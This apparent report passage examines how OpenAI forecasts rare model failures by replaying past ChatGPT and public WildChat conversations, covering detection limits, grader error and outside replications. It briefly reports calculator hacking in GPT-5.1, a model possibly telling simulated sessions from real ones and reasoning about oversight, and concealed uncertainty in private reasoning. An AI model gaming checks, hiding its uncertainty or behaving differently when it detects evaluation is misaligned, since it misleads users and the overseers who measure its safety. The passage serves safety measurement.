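OpenAI places more weight on its comparison of real and simulated sessions, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra may detect signs of simulation that Sol misses. More reassuringly, the system card also reports that reasoning about oversight was almost equally common in real and simulated sessions.

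### The rarest failure that replay can measure

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It does not explain this figure, but at that rate a sample of 200,000 replies contains one failure on average.

The paper gives a higher limit, 1 in 35,000, for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. Its audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations assumes that reviewers will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. To keep the chance of missing any of up to ten new behaviours below 5%, each must have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an average of 20 appearances in 700,000. Little evidence supports the assumption about reviewers. In a retrospective test, the automated audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

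The table shows how many failures each rate would produce in a billion replies.

| True failure rate | Failures per billion replies | Chance of none in 200,000 replays | Replays for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | about 28,600 | 0.3% | about 105,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 37% | about 600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 82% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 98% | about 30 million |

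A behaviour whose rate is just below OpenAI's limit could therefore produce almost 5,000 harmful replies per billion without appearing in the forecast. If 200,000 replays contained no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15,000 per billion.

Failures at rates well above the limit also add up. GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 equals 37,000 per billion. OpenAI's earlier reports on users in crisis did not give a rate of unsafe replies in actual use.

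Comparing the forecast with the outcome does not correct for grader error, because both use the same grader. False alarms could inflate both by the same amount, and a type of failure that the grader never catches would be missing from both.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could apply importance sampling to risky conversations. This would lower the limit for failures that old conversations can trigger. It would not help with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because nobody could have used that tool or ability in the old conversations.

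### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use ChatGPT's private records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to earlier OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting predictions of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons.

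*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the conversations predate that model by more than a year.

The forecasts were much worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. They also give an average error of only 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, most of which belongs to the same categories, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. WildChat has few such conversations, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages.

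Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader had no access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, because the grader has to compare the model's answer to the user with its private reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic test for severe misbehaviour in artificial conversations, and the replay and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal a general tendency toward severe misbehaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri's scores may mostly reflect common faults, in which case the agreement is no evidence about rare ones.

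### What outsiders can check

Because OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, others can see what it predicted and when, and can check the scoring against the published rates. They cannot draw a new sample of conversations, find failures that the graders missed or examine the traffic that OpenAI excluded.

No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the company's results without an outside check. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the attention to real traffic and argues that a few hateful statements under adversarial prompting matter little if such output is rare in practice. That argument is reasonable for offensive language, but not for an error that could kill someone. The commentator also complains that changes in method make many of OpenAI's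 results incompatible with those in earlier reports.

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future reports.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It called both changes significant, using a threshold that gives a category with no real change up to a 10% chance of being called significant. It did not correct for testing several categories. Outsiders could check these forecasts if OpenAI publishes the actual rates and keeps the graders the same.
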